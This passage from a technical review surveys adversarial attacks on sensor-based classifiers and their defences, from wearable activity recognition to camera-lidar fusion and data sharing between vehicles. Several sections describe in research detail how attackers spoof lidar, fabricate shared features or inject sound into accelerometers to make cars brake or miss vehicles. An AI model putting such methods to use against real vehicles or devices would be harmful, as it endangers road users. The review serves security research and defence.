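for every statistic. Any features computed from X′ are realisable as statistics, because they come from an actual sequence of numbers. Belkhouja and Doppa argue that the usual limits on the size of a perturbation suit time series badly, since signals with sparse peaks or fast oscillations can turn into examples of another class while the perturbation stays small.

The attack builds the new signal as a polynomial in the old one:

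X′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂X² + …

Each reading in the window has its own coefficients, which an optimiser adjusts to reduce the sum of two losses. The first is high until the classifier outputs the wrong label that the attacker wants, and the second is high when the statistics move. Because the second loss is a penalty, it keeps the statistics close but doesn't guarantee that they stay within the limits.

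Belkhouja and Doppa state a theorem that polynomial changes reach more adversarial signals than adding a perturbation does. This cannot be literally true for a single window, because adding δ = X′ − X to the original signal X reproduces any polynomial result X′. Polynomial changes do have an advantage in universal attacks, which apply the same rule to every window. Fixed polynomial coefficients produce a change that depends on the signal, whereas a fixed δ adds the same numbers each time.

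The method fooled convolutional networks that classify raw signals, including some adversarially trained with FGSM, PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Such networks evidently respond to changes that barely affect summary statistics, which is a limited point in favour of computed features. For example, a window that alternates between 0.9 g and 1.1 g at every reading has the same mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation as one that stays at 0.9 g for the first half and at 1.1 g for the second. A head that receives only these four numbers cannot be fooled by swapping one window for the other, but it also cannot distinguish rapid shaking from a single change of posture. And an attacker who knew that the head used these statistics would change them instead of preserving them.

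TSA-STAT also offers certificates, which are proofs that no change within some limit alters the classifier's answer. The method adds random noise to a window many times and records how often the classifier gives each label. It then asks how far the average of the noise could shift before the most common label might change. With p₁ and p₂ as the shares of the two most common labels, the certified shift grows with

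−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2 · [½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α)))

where α is a number that the method chooses to get the best guarantee. If the two labels are equally common, the expression is zero and the method certifies nothing. If they have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51 for α close to 1.

The theorem concerns noise whose average has shifted, although Belkhouja and Doppa describe the result as covering every signal whose statistics stay within the bound. That wider claim can't hold when the mean is the only statistic used. Vertical acceleration averages about 1 g both when a person stands still and when they walk steadily, and a classifier that had to give both the same label would be useless.

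### Attacks made on one wearable and used on another

An attacker who cannot inspect a device may compute perturbations on a similar one and hope they transfer. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024), in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*, tested this with accelerometer data from three public datasets. UCI contains laboratory recordings from phones worn at the waist, MHEALTH contains data from sensors at the chest, wrist and ankle, and Daily Log contains recordings of people's ordinary routines. The goal of the targeted attacks was to make the classifier report "sitting".

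| Where the attack came from and where it went | What the attacker changed | Success with any wrong label | Success with "sitting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network to other types of classifier | 45 computed features | Mostly high | At most 76% |
| One group of people to another | Raw signal | High, lower for Daily Log | Unsuccessful |
| Chest sensor to ankle sensor | Raw signal | 0–40% | Almost 0% |
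| Wrist sensor to chest sensor | Raw signal | Up to more than 90% | Up to 80% |
| UCI to MHEALTH | Raw signal | 0.03–40.2% | 0% |
| Daily Log to UCI | Raw signal | 5.5–82.5% | 0.05–11.7% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh gave the attacker large budgets. They scaled the data to run from −1 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1 to 0.9, or 5% to 45% of the full range. If the recorded readings run from −2 g to 2 g, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change every reading by 1 g, the acceleration due to gravity. Success rates between datasets were highest at the largest budget, where almost any disturbance might confuse a classifier. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how much of this success is due to the attack.

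The attacks that found the smallest perturbations transferred worst. The Carlini–Wagner attack always succeeded against the Daily Log model it was computed for, but it fooled the UCI model at most 6% of the time. A perturbation just large enough to cross one model's decision boundary often fails to cross another's. By contrast, FGSM's success rate rose from 11.8% at the smallest perturbation budget to 82.5% at the largest.

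The body-position results are harder to explain. Sah and Ghasemzadeh attribute the good transfer from wrist to chest to the sensors being close together. They also argue that attacks transfer when two models have learned similar features, which they test by measuring how well each model classifies the other's data. But the chest model classified only 23.6% of clean wrist windows correctly, little better than the ankle model's 18.8% on chest windows. The success rate for causing any wrong label counts only windows that the target model classified correctly before the attack, so the rate above 90% applies to less than a quarter of the wrist windows. The output of a model with accuracy this low may also be easy to change.

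Sah and Ghasemzadeh made perturbations for a nearest-neighbour classifier, using a smooth substitute to obtain gradients. These succeeded 86.0% of the time against that classifier and 77% to 90% of the time against five other types. In *Adar*, a nearest-neighbour classifier had looked the most robust of several types, but the perturbations in that test came from a deep network. Decision trees were harder to attack, but the attack computed on the tree itself was weaker than the one transferred from a neural network, which suggests that the tree's lack of gradients hindered the search.

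These results don't settle whether attacks transfer more easily with computed features or with raw signals. The tests between types of classifier used computed features because several of the classifiers could not work with raw windows, and all the other tests used raw signals. The study suggests that differences between people and devices make it harder for an attacker to produce one particular wrong answer. Sah and Ghasemzadeh recommend personalising a model to its user as a defence against transferred attacks, but that would help only while the attacker has no recordings of the user.

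### Controlling only one sensor

An attacker may be able to compromise one wearable while the others keep working. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) studied a system with devices on the chest, right wrist and left ankle, which together supply 23 streams of readings. The attacker knows the classifier and can read and change the nine streams from the ankle, but cannot observe the other 14 during the attack.

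The researchers trained a network, the generator, to turn ankle readings into a perturbation that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong activity. Training it required some idea of the simultaneous chest and wrist readings. In the most favourable case, where the attacker had real recordings from all three devices for training, the attack succeeded more than half the time for every combination of true and false activity. For some combinations, such as making arm raising look like knee bending, it succeeded every time.

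In the other cases, a second network estimated the missing readings from the ankle data, after being trained on data from five people or only three. With three people, the estimates were less accurate and the attack succeeded less often. It still usually made arm raising look like walking, but mostly failed to make it look like jogging or jumping. Kurniawan and colleagues traced the difference to which sensors the classifier relies on. It recognises walking in the attacked data mainly from the ankle readings, which the attacker controls. When the result depends more on the chest and wrist sensors, the attacker has to know their readings.

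The ankle sensor was a good target for the attacker. A model given only ankle data recognised each activity at least 88% of the time, while one given only chest data could hardly tell standing from sitting. A compromised chest sensor might have had much less influence.

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers more sensors on the same dataset. Each attack perturbs only one of eight sensor groups, such as the wrist gyroscope, and the goal is to make the classifier output each of 12 activities in turn. Targeted attacks succeeded 96.5% of the time overall, and the rates were 99.8% for accelerometers, 96.7% to 99.0% for gyroscopes and 91.0% to 95.5% for magnetometers. The attack uses the gradient of the whole classifier to compute a separate perturbation for every window. This requires the current readings of all the sensors, so the attacker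 must know much more than the one with the hacked ankle device.

The paper attributes an 8% improvement over PGD to combining it with the Carlini–Wagner attack. But the combined attack had a budget of 0.6 and the PGD version only 0.2, so the larger budget may explain the improvement. Perturbations made for one sensor worked on another only 28% to 42% of the time.

### Recent defences for motion data

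*WearGuard* (2025) cleans the signal before classifying it, using an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input) to estimate the original readings. Further training makes the classifier's internal features consistent over time and preserves the relationships between activities. Under four types of attack, the system recovered more than 85% of its clean accuracy. For a classifier that is normally 93% accurate, that would mean at least 79%. This result is stronger evidence of security if the attacks followed the gradient through the autoencoder, because image purifiers with similarly good early results lost most of their accuracy once attackers did this.

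Randomly processing the signal before classification is a defence that needs less computation. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) tests methods that add noise, delete readings or smooth the signal. The strongest version trains six models, one for each of five such methods and one without any, and averages their outputs. The results below are for one type of network on a standard archive of 128 time-series datasets, with attacks that change each reading by up to 0.1.

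| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial training | 80.7% | 53.8% |
| One model, processing chosen at random each time | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of six models | 83.9% | 55.9% |

Training all six models took less than a third of the time that adversarial training took. Han argues on theoretical grounds that random processing breaks the alignment between the attacker's gradient and the model's gradient when the model classifies the signal. But an attacker can restore much of that alignment by averaging over the random choices, as happened with images, and none of the six attacks tested was designed to do this. The archive also covers many kinds of time series, so the figures are only a rough guide to inertial data.

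In *Adar*, adversarial training of the feature network raised its accuracy on adversarial examples by 49.1% in the worst case and lowered its accuracy on clean examples by 13.2%. That drop in clean accuracy is large for a fitness tracker, which will probably never be attacked but has to count steps every day.

### Natural distortion is a different test

Several studies compare computed and learned motion features under ordinary changes, such as a new user or a slightly rotated phone. Readers can easily mistake their results for evidence about attacks.

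Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*, used accelerometer recordings from five public datasets. They trained simple classifiers on 192 computed features and convolutional networks on the raw windows. The networks did better when the test data resembled the training data, but the computed features overtook them as the test data became less similar, for example when they came from a different dataset.

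Yao and colleagues found that the same kind of feature was fragile. Mild noise could change some features by more than 20%, a rotation of less than ten degrees by more than 12%, and a small shift in time by more than 8%. Some families of features stayed fairly stable while others changed sharply. The two findings are compatible because Bento and colleagues measured how often the final answer was right, while Yao and colleagues measured how much the features changed, and a feature can change by 20% without changing the answer from walking to sitting.

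Neither study tested changes chosen to cause errors. Features that carry over well to new users could still leave the head very sensitive to changes in a few directions. Yao and colleagues' results at least rule out one simple version of the popular idea, that summarising a window smooths away small disturbances of any kind.

### Sound, sampling and filters

The digital attacks above assume that someone can change the sensor readings. *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* cites work on two ways to do this. In work by Son and colleagues, malicious apps injected false sensor data into the operating system. Trippel and colleagues showed that sound at an accelerometer's resonant frequency can compromise the sensor.

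Resonant frequencies are usually far above those of human movement, so a low-pass filter may remove the false signal, depending on where the filter sits. A sensor produces a continuous electrical signal, which a converter then samples at regular intervals. A filter before the converter can weaken a fast vibration. If that filter is missing or too weak, sampling can turn the fast vibration into a slow one, an effect called aliasing.

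For example, suppose a device takes 50 samples per second and the mass vibrates 51 times per second. Between two samples, the vibration completes one full cycle and a fiftieth of the next. The samples show only the fiftieth, so they are identical to those of a movement that repeats once per second:

sin(2π · 51 · n/50) = sin(2π · n/50)

for every sample number n. At exactly 50 vibrations per second, all the samples are equal and the device records a constant acceleration. No later filter can undo this by frequency alone, because the recorded numbers are the same as those of a real slow movement.

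An overloaded amplifier can cause a similar problem before sampling. Suppose a sensor at rest measures 1 g of gravity and can't represent values above 2 g. A vibration of 3 g in each direction should make the signal swing between −2 g and 4 g, with an average of 1 g. The amplifier cuts off everything above 2 g, which lowers the average to about 0.49 g. A low-pass filter after the amplifier removes the vibration but keeps the false average, so its output is steady but wrong.

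Computed features offer little protection against either effect. An aliased vibration averages to zero over a whole number of cycles, as in the averaging example, but its standard deviation and dominant frequency remain. The extractor computes both accurately, but they describe a movement that never took place, and a false rhythm of two cycles per second looks much like someone's steps.

However, sound gives an attacker only coarse control. An attacker can set only the frequency, strength and timing of a steady tone, whereas the attacks on the convolutional network could change each reading in the window separately. Many adversarial perturbations that work on recorded data may therefore be impossible to produce with sound. The success rates of digital attacks don't measure how likely an acoustic attack is to succeed, on raw signals or on features. The more reliable remedies, which act before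 feature extraction, include a stronger filter ahead of the converter, an amplifier with more headroom, and slightly irregular sampling times, which spread an aliased vibration into something closer to noise.

Drones and phones often pass inertial readings through a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction of the device's state with each new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction)

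The gain K lies between 0 and 1 in the simplest case and is small when the filter models the sensor as noisy. A small gain suppresses random errors, as averaging does, but the standard filter assumes that errors average zero, and a constant false offset violates that assumption. If the true value is constant and K is 0.1, each measurement moves the estimate a tenth of the remaining distance to the false value, so the estimate includes about 90% of the offset after 22 measurements. At 50 measurements per second, that takes less than half a second. The filter can detect the offset only by comparing the sensor with an independent measurement of the same quantity.

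### Estimating a path instead of an activity

Inertial sensors are also used for odometry, which estimates how far and in which direction a device has moved. Newer systems use neural networks to estimate speed or displacement from windows of inertial readings, sometimes together with camera images. Research on adversarial attacks against inertial models has mostly studied activity recognition, and there is little evidence about learned odometry, with or without a camera.

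The results for activity recognition don't carry over directly to odometry, because a classifier's error affects only one window while odometry errors accumulate. In a system that integrates acceleration, an undetected offset b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An offset of 0.01 g causes an error of about 5 metres after 10 seconds and 177 metres after a minute. A network that estimates speed separately for each window could limit this growth, since an error of 0.1 metres per second adds up to only 6 metres in a minute. It might also have learned which speeds are plausible for a person on foot. But a perturbation that pushed every window's estimate slightly in the same direction would still move the path off course, without any single window looking wrong.

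A system with a camera can correct inertial drift by tracking fixed points in the scene. To keep it off course, an attacker would have to make the false motion agree with the images, disturb the images as well, or rely on the system to weight the inertial data over the images.

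## Is it safer to combine features than raw data?

A second sensor can expose an attack on the first, but only if the system combines their data in a way that lets the intact data outweigh the false data. A self-driving car can combine its camera image with its lidar scan before or after extracting features. Cars that share data by radio can also combine it at either stage, but an attacker may own one of the other cars.

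### Early and late fusion in one car

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built an early-fusion and a late-fusion model from YOLOv4, a standard detector that draws boxes on images. They turned each lidar scan into two image channels. One gives an estimated depth for every pixel, and the other the distance to the lidar point that the estimate came from. In early fusion, the detector takes these two channels and the camera's three colours as one five-channel image. In late fusion, one network extracts features from the camera image, another extracts them from the lidar channels, and a shared head takes both sets.

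Other researchers use these terms differently. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) counts combining features as early fusion. In work on cars that share data, late fusion usually means combining finished boxes, and combining features is called intermediate fusion.

On unaltered recordings from Waymo's cars, early fusion had a mean average precision of 0.361 and late fusion 0.350, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same detector scored 0.322 with the camera alone and 0.238 with the lidar alone. Wang and colleagues then used PGD to attack one sensor at a time, altering either the whole image or scan or only the parts inside the boxes around cars. Fusion models generally withstood these attacks better than single-sensor models did. Early fusion was much more robust than late fusion against whole-image attacks, but the difference was almost negligible in the other three tests.

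Every attack changed the same sensor data within the same limits, whichever model was the target. This avoids having to compare attacks on pixels with attacks on features, which are measured in different units. But the test set had only 202 frames, and the late-fusion model had two feature extractors instead of one, so the models differed in more than the stage of fusion.

In theory, there is no reason to expect late fusion to be safer, because a large enough early-fusion network could reproduce any late-fusion network exactly by keeping camera and lidar data separate until their features are combined. But training may not find the best early-fusion network. One possible reason for the experimental result is that late fusion lets an attacker distort the camera features before lidar data can reduce the distortion, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

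After adversarial training, early and late fusion were about equally robust. Their scores on clean data were also close. Early fusion scored 0.301 and late fusion 0.295 after training on attacks on whole lidar scans, and they scored 0.338 and 0.331 after training on attacks that moved only the points on cars.

Early fusion lost its lead partly because adversarial training harmed it. Training on whole-image attacks cut its score on unattacked data from 0.361 to 0.200 and made it less robust to all but the strongest image attacks. Training on attacks against one sensor also tended to make the models more vulnerable to attacks on the other. Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided some of these problems but improved robustness only slightly.

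### Attacks through the camera

Lidar measures distance directly, so one might expect a fusion model to ignore a camera image that contradicts the lidar. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Sensor Adversarial Traits* with AVOD, a detector that combines camera and lidar features. They paired images from some scenes with lidar scans from others, in 360,000 combinations, and AVOD still placed 91% of boxes correctly for the lidar scene.

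Yet optimised changes to the image alone made AVOD miss 94.17% of the vehicles it had previously detected, and attempts to make it report a nonexistent vehicle succeeded 89.1% of the time. Testing with an unrelated image, like testing with random noise, is a poor way to judge security. AVOD's reliance on lidar did make false vehicles harder to create, requiring changes to each pixel more than four times as large as those needed to hide a real vehicle. Adversarial training reduced the success rates to 63% for hiding vehicles and 51% for creating them.

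An attacker on the street can build an object that a car's camera and lidar will both record, even without being able to edit the car's images. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes one designed to sit on a vehicle's roof and simulates how it would appear to both sensors. Its shape and colours were the same for every vehicle and scene in a dataset. The target was MMF, a detector that extracts features from each sensor separately, then projects the image features into 3D space and combines them with the lidar features.

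The table shows the share of attempts that made the detector miss the vehicle or report something that did not exist. XENITH is a large set of recordings from North American cities. The object was always visible to both sensors, but the researchers could optimise it against the network's lidar branch, its image branch or both.

| Detector | Branch the object targets | Success, KITTI | Success, XENITH |
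|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 33.23% | 32.60% |
| Camera and lidar | None (random object) | 7.64% | 9.17% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 10.11% | 15.33% |
| Camera and lidar | Image | 28.43% | 49.59% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 34.68% | 49.76% |

Adding a camera made attacks through the lidar branch much less effective, but attackers could exploit the image branch instead. Tu and colleagues conclude that the camera makes the detector more vulnerable overall. The results on XENITH clearly support this, but on KITTI the success rate of the best attack hardly changed.

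The object also caused false detections far from the vehicle that carried it. A pixel records direction but not distance, so an object 10 metres away and a wall 60 metres away can occupy neighbouring pixels. MMF projects each lidar point onto the image to find its image features. Each feature depends on an area larger than one pixel, so the object can influence the wall's features. Points can also land on the wrong pixels when the car is moving, because a lidar scans gradually as it rotates while a camera captures the whole image at once. Early fusion has the same timing problem, because it also has to match points to pixels.

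These false detections were hard to prevent. On XENITH, Tu and colleagues combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the image features. This cut the share of vehicles that the detector missed because of the object from 43.15% to 3.57%, but the share of attacks that created a false detection fell only from 11.77% to 7.53%. JPEG compression hardly changed the attack's overall success rate.

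Cheng and colleagues used printed patches, which are cheaper than shaped objects, to attack six fusion detectors through the camera. They first computed which parts of an image each detector was most sensitive to. Four were sensitive mainly to the vehicles and pedestrians, while the other two, both called BEVFusion, were also sensitive to the road and the rest of the background. A patch on the road reduced average precision from 0.824 to 0.353 for one BEVFusion detector and from 0.886 to 0.553 for the other, but it had almost no effect on the remaining four detectors.

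A patch on the target object worked against all six detectors, lowering their average confidence in the object from 0.728 to 0.156. PointAugmenting, which adds image features to the lidar input instead of combining features from both sensors, did no better than the rest. Its confidence fell from 0.734 to 0.177. For comparison, a camera-only detector's confidence fell from 0.955 to 0.095. The lidar data therefore gave only modest protection, however the detector used them.

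### The frustum attack

Fusion can also fail when the attacker controls only the lidar data. Ordinary spoofing, which fools lidar-only detectors, tends to fail against fusion because the camera image shows no car where the false points are. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton et al., 2022) shows that an attacker can avoid this mismatch by placing the false points in line with a real car.

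The pixels that show the real car correspond to a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens with distance from the camera. Anything inside that region appears at the same place in the image. If a car 1.8 metres wide is 20 metres away, its frustum is 3.6 metres wide at 40 metres, so false points in the shape of a second car fit inside it easily. These points agree with the camera image, which shows a car in that direction. The detector may then report a car at the wrong distance.

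This attack needs no knowledge of the model's internals, and it worked against all eight detectors that Hallyburton and colleagues tested, with and without cameras. Combining features instead of raw data does not remove the weakness, because both sensors place the car in the same direction. The car's apparent size is the best clue in the image, because it is too large for a car 40 metres away. To resist the attack, a detector would have to learn to give that clue more weight than the lidar's direct measurement of distance.

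### What a dishonest car can send

Cars that share data can detect objects that a building or a lorry hides from one of them. They can send raw lidar points, feature maps or finished boxes. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, describe the receiving car's output as

y = g(f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ))

where V is the receiving car's own lidar scan, A is the attacker's scan and the Xs are scans from honest cars. The function f is the processing before transmission, g is everything after it, and δ is the attacker's change. If the cars send raw points, f does nothing and δ moves the points. If they send feature maps, f is the feature extractor and δ is a feature attack, so no sensor has to be able to produce the result. If they send boxes, the attacker simply adds a false one to the list.

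To be believable, a raw lidar point must lie along one of the sensor's beams, with nothing solid between it and the sensor. To fake a car, Zhang and colleagues place a 3D model of one at the chosen location, calculate where the attacker's beams would hit it, and move the points there. This requires no access to the detector.

Making a real car disappear is harder. Replacing its points with ground points succeeded only 5% of the time, so they searched for a shape whose points the detector would not recognise as an object. This search required running the detector many times.

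To attack shared features, an attacker has to know how the rest of the network interprets them. An outsider can read a point's position from its coordinates but can't tell from a feature map which values will make the detector report a car. Zhang and colleagues add dense false points to the attacker's own scan, run the feature extractor on the result, and refine the features with one PGD step per frame. This step needs the gradient of the whole detector, which the attacker can usually compute because each participating car carries a copy of the model. The attack keeps the refined features within their normal range of values but doesn't otherwise limit their size. It takes 89 milliseconds per frame, and the attacker can compute it one frame ahead.

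The researchers tested each method on 300 simulated scenarios, each with three to five cars. The overlap in the table is the area shared by the false box and the intended one, divided by the total area they cover.

| Data the cars share | Attacker's goal | Success rate | Overlap with the intended box | Average precision lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | Add a car | 86.0% | 0.55 | 0.4% |
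| Raw points | Remove a car | 87.3% | – | 0.5% |
| Feature maps | Add a car | 90.0% | 0.46 | 2.0% |
| Feature maps | Remove a car | 99.3% | – | 3.9% |
| Boxes | Add a car | 98.7% | 0.96 | 0% |
| Boxes | Remove a car | 0.3% | – | 0% |

The success rates are generous, since an added car counts if its box overlaps the intended one at all. Even so, feature sharing was no harder to attack than raw-point sharing. Attacks on raw points produced more accurate boxes, because the attacker could shape the false car directly. Feature attacks made the detector more confident in the false car, with an average score of 0.71 versus 0.38. They also did more damage elsewhere in the scene, because convolutional layers spread a change in one cell to its neighbours.

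Processing data more before sending it does not consistently make sharing safer. Of raw data, features and boxes, boxes are the most processed. An attacker can trivially add a false car by sending a box for it, but will find it almost impossible to remove a real car, because any honest car that sees it will send its own box.

Attacks on shared features also work at longer range. An attacker who alters raw points can move only those on its own lidar beams, and few of those beams hit a distant target. Zhang and colleagues tested both attacks on one recording from three real cars at a test site, in which the victim was turning right more than 30 metres from the attacker. When the cars shared raw points, the attacker couldn't easily create a fake car directly in front of the victim, so the researchers created one whose path crossed the victim's. It appeared in 76% of frames, and Baidu's Apollo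 software stopped to let it pass. When the cars shared features, the attacker could place a fake obstacle right in front of the victim in 92% of frames.

### Why honest features weaken an attack

Feature sharing does hinder attackers who do not know the model. Zhang and colleagues turned the false points from their raw-point attack into features without refining them, and the attack succeeded much less often because the honest cars' features conflicted with the false ones.

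For example, suppose the receiving car averages the features from three cars, and a feature is 0 for empty road and 6 for a car. If the road is empty but one of the three sends a 6, the average rises only to 2, which may be too low for a detection. Merging point clouds doesn't give this protection, because the other cars can add points but can't cancel false ones. Most systems use a learned rule instead of a simple average, but correct features can still counteract false ones.

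Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) suggest in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that batch normalisation also absorbs moderate changes, because its statistics match features of normal size. This is doubtful, because a deployed network usually keeps those statistics fixed, so the layer scales small and large changes by the same factor.

Whatever the cause, an attacker can overcome it by sending larger values. In one example, the attacker tried to shift a car's detected position. False features of normal size produced a box that overlapped the intended one by 0.31. Multiplying the features by 1.5 raised the overlap to 0.71, but multiplying them by 2.5 or more lowered it to just over 0.6, because the detector's training had not included such large values.

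### Checking the data from other cars

A receiving car can check whether raw points fit the geometry of a lidar. This limits what an attacker can send, but an attacker who simulates a lidar accurately can stay within the limits. Zhang and colleagues tested CARLO, a defence by Sun and colleagues that looks for beams passing through a car that should be solid. It detected 77.7% of the raw-point attacks, with false alarms in 3.9% of cases. These attacks were easy to detect because they let some beams pass through the surface of the fake car to cover more of it with points. When Zhang and colleagues changed the attack so that beams stopped at the surface, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

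Feature maps are harder to check than raw data. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024) note in *CP-Guard* that people can't interpret them by eye, so moderate changes go unnoticed. Software also has difficulty, because the values in a feature map have no rule comparable to the physical one against a lidar beam passing through a car. A receiver can reject values outside the normal range, but the attack by Zhang and colleagues already avoids those.

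Most defences therefore check the result of combining the data. In the system Zhang and colleagues propose, each car also sends a small map that marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver raises an alarm if a detected box lies on ground that another car marked as free, or if no box covers ground marked as occupied. This check works for both raw points and features.

They report that it detects 91.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 3%. The detection rates for individual attacks on raw points and features are lower, at 81% to 84%, possibly because these include scenarios in which the attack failed. The check works only where at least one honest car can see the place in question. In the simulations, honest cars covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim.

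CP-Guard compares the combined result with what the receiving car sees by itself. If the two differ too much, it splits the other cars into two groups, tests each group, and keeps splitting the suspicious groups until it finds the cars sending false data. Hu and colleagues tested it on a task that labels every part of a top-down map as road, vehicle, building and so on, and scored the overlap with the correct map from 0 to 100. Sharing features raised the score by only 3.4 points, from 37.09 for a single car to 40.45. Without CP-Guard, a PGD attack on the shared features then lowered it by 26 points, to 14.34. CP-Guard restored it to 39.34.

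This method has to assume that the receiving car's own view is correct. If it allows too little disagreement with that view, it also rejects honest cars that report something new, and the score falls towards that of a single car.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, drop the assumption that the receiving car's own data are reliable, since an attacker might spoof its lidar. Their defence compares the boxes detected in each frame with those in the previous one. The similarity was about 0.8 in normal driving but rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. When a frame looks suspicious, the defence divides the cars into two groups and checks each group's combined result against the last reliable frame.

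The share of checks that succeed gives an estimate of the number of dishonest cars. A random group avoids any particular car about half the time, so it avoids all k dishonest cars with a probability of about 1/2ᵏ. If a share η of the checks succeeds, then

k ≈ log₂(1/η)

and a success rate of one in four suggests two dishonest cars. The defence also keeps a record for each car, and excludes those that almost never belong to a successful group.

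With two dishonest cars out of five, PGD attacks on the features reduced average precision from 80.7% to 17.0%, despite the three honest cars' features. The defence restored it to 68.9%, compared with 56.4% for a single car. Across three types of attack, Yu and colleagues recovered 79.4% to 86.9% of the lost precision. They needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, while CP-Guard's method for finding dishonest cars needed 6.7. However, identifying the attackers took longer with many cars, up to 500 frames for 20 cars, or 50 seconds at ten frames per second.

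### Attacks too small to trigger an alarm

These defences look for large contradictions, such as a car detected on an empty road. Zhang, Zhang and Mao instead shift the detected position of a real car by 0.5 to 2 metres. The shifted box still overlaps the correct one, so it contradicts very little. It is probably also similar to the box in the previous frame, which would make the attack hard to detect with Yu and colleagues' method.

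To compute the false features, the attacker simulates four lidars around the shifted position and runs the resulting points through the feature extractor. The attacker then enlarges the features, and a small neural network corrects them. This network needs no features from other cars, and the whole process takes about 36 milliseconds per frame. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also propose a defence, PoseGuard, which compares different cars' features only inside the box of a nearby object, because a change to about 50 of a map's 140,000 cells disappears in an average over the whole map.

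The table compares the full attack with a simpler version that neither resizes nor corrects the features. An attack succeeds if the overlap between the detected box and the intended one exceeds 0.5. PoseGuard's detection rates are for a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Fusion method and data | Normal-size features: success / detected | Full attack: success / detected |
|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 41.7% / 9.3% | 75.0% / 96.0% |
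| V2VNet, simulated | 67.7% / 15.0% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 62.0% / 10.0% | 93.3% / 98.0% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 58.0% / 9.0% | 76.0% / 80.5% |

PoseGuard detects the full attack well, mostly because the enlarged features stand out. But the attacker can leave them at normal size and still succeed 42% to 68% of the time, and PoseGuard is unlikely to detect this. These results also suggest that unaltered features weaken an attack less than the 2023 study implied. That may be because shifting a car that exists is easier than inventing one, or because four simulated lidars produce denser points than one.

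Small shifts in where a car detects other vehicles can change how it drives. In a simulation where the victim reacted to what it detected, the attacker made a car in the next lane appear to move towards the victim's lane by at most 0.5 metres per frame. The victim braked unnecessarily on 9 of 12 roads and lost about half its speed within a second on average. In 10 other runs, the attacker made a stopped vehicle in the victim's lane appear to be outside it, and the victim braked dangerously late in four.

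PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 of these runs. In tests on recorded and simulated drives with the same limit on the shift, it detected 49% to 84% of attacks, while the free-space check from 2023 detected only 5% to 13%.

### What access means on a network

Sending features to other cars exposes the features to attackers, as happened when a phone and a server shared the work of a classifier. An outsider must still break the link's cryptographic protection to alter the features in transit. The owner of a participating car can avoid this step by having the car sign false features with its own valid key. Authentication would correctly identify the car as the sender but would not show whether the features came from a real scan.

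The attacker controls the message whether it contains raw points or features. Sending raw points would limit what the attacker could do, because the receiver could check the points and would extract the features itself. But raw points take up much more bandwidth, which Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider impractical.

Using different models in different cars doesn't prevent the attack either. Cars with different feature extractors can cooperate by translating their features into a common format. Zhang, Zhang and Mao computed their attack on one model and sent it to a car with another. The translation preserved the false position, and the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% when both cars used the same model.

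Secure hardware could certify that a car computed its features with unmodified software. Each car would need that hardware, and certification would delay data that is useful for only a fraction of a second. Certification would also not help if someone had spoofed the car's lidar, because the unmodified software would extract features from false points. A receiving car could instead ignore other cars' data wherever its own sensors are good enough. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider it an open problem to do this without losing the objects that only other cars can see.
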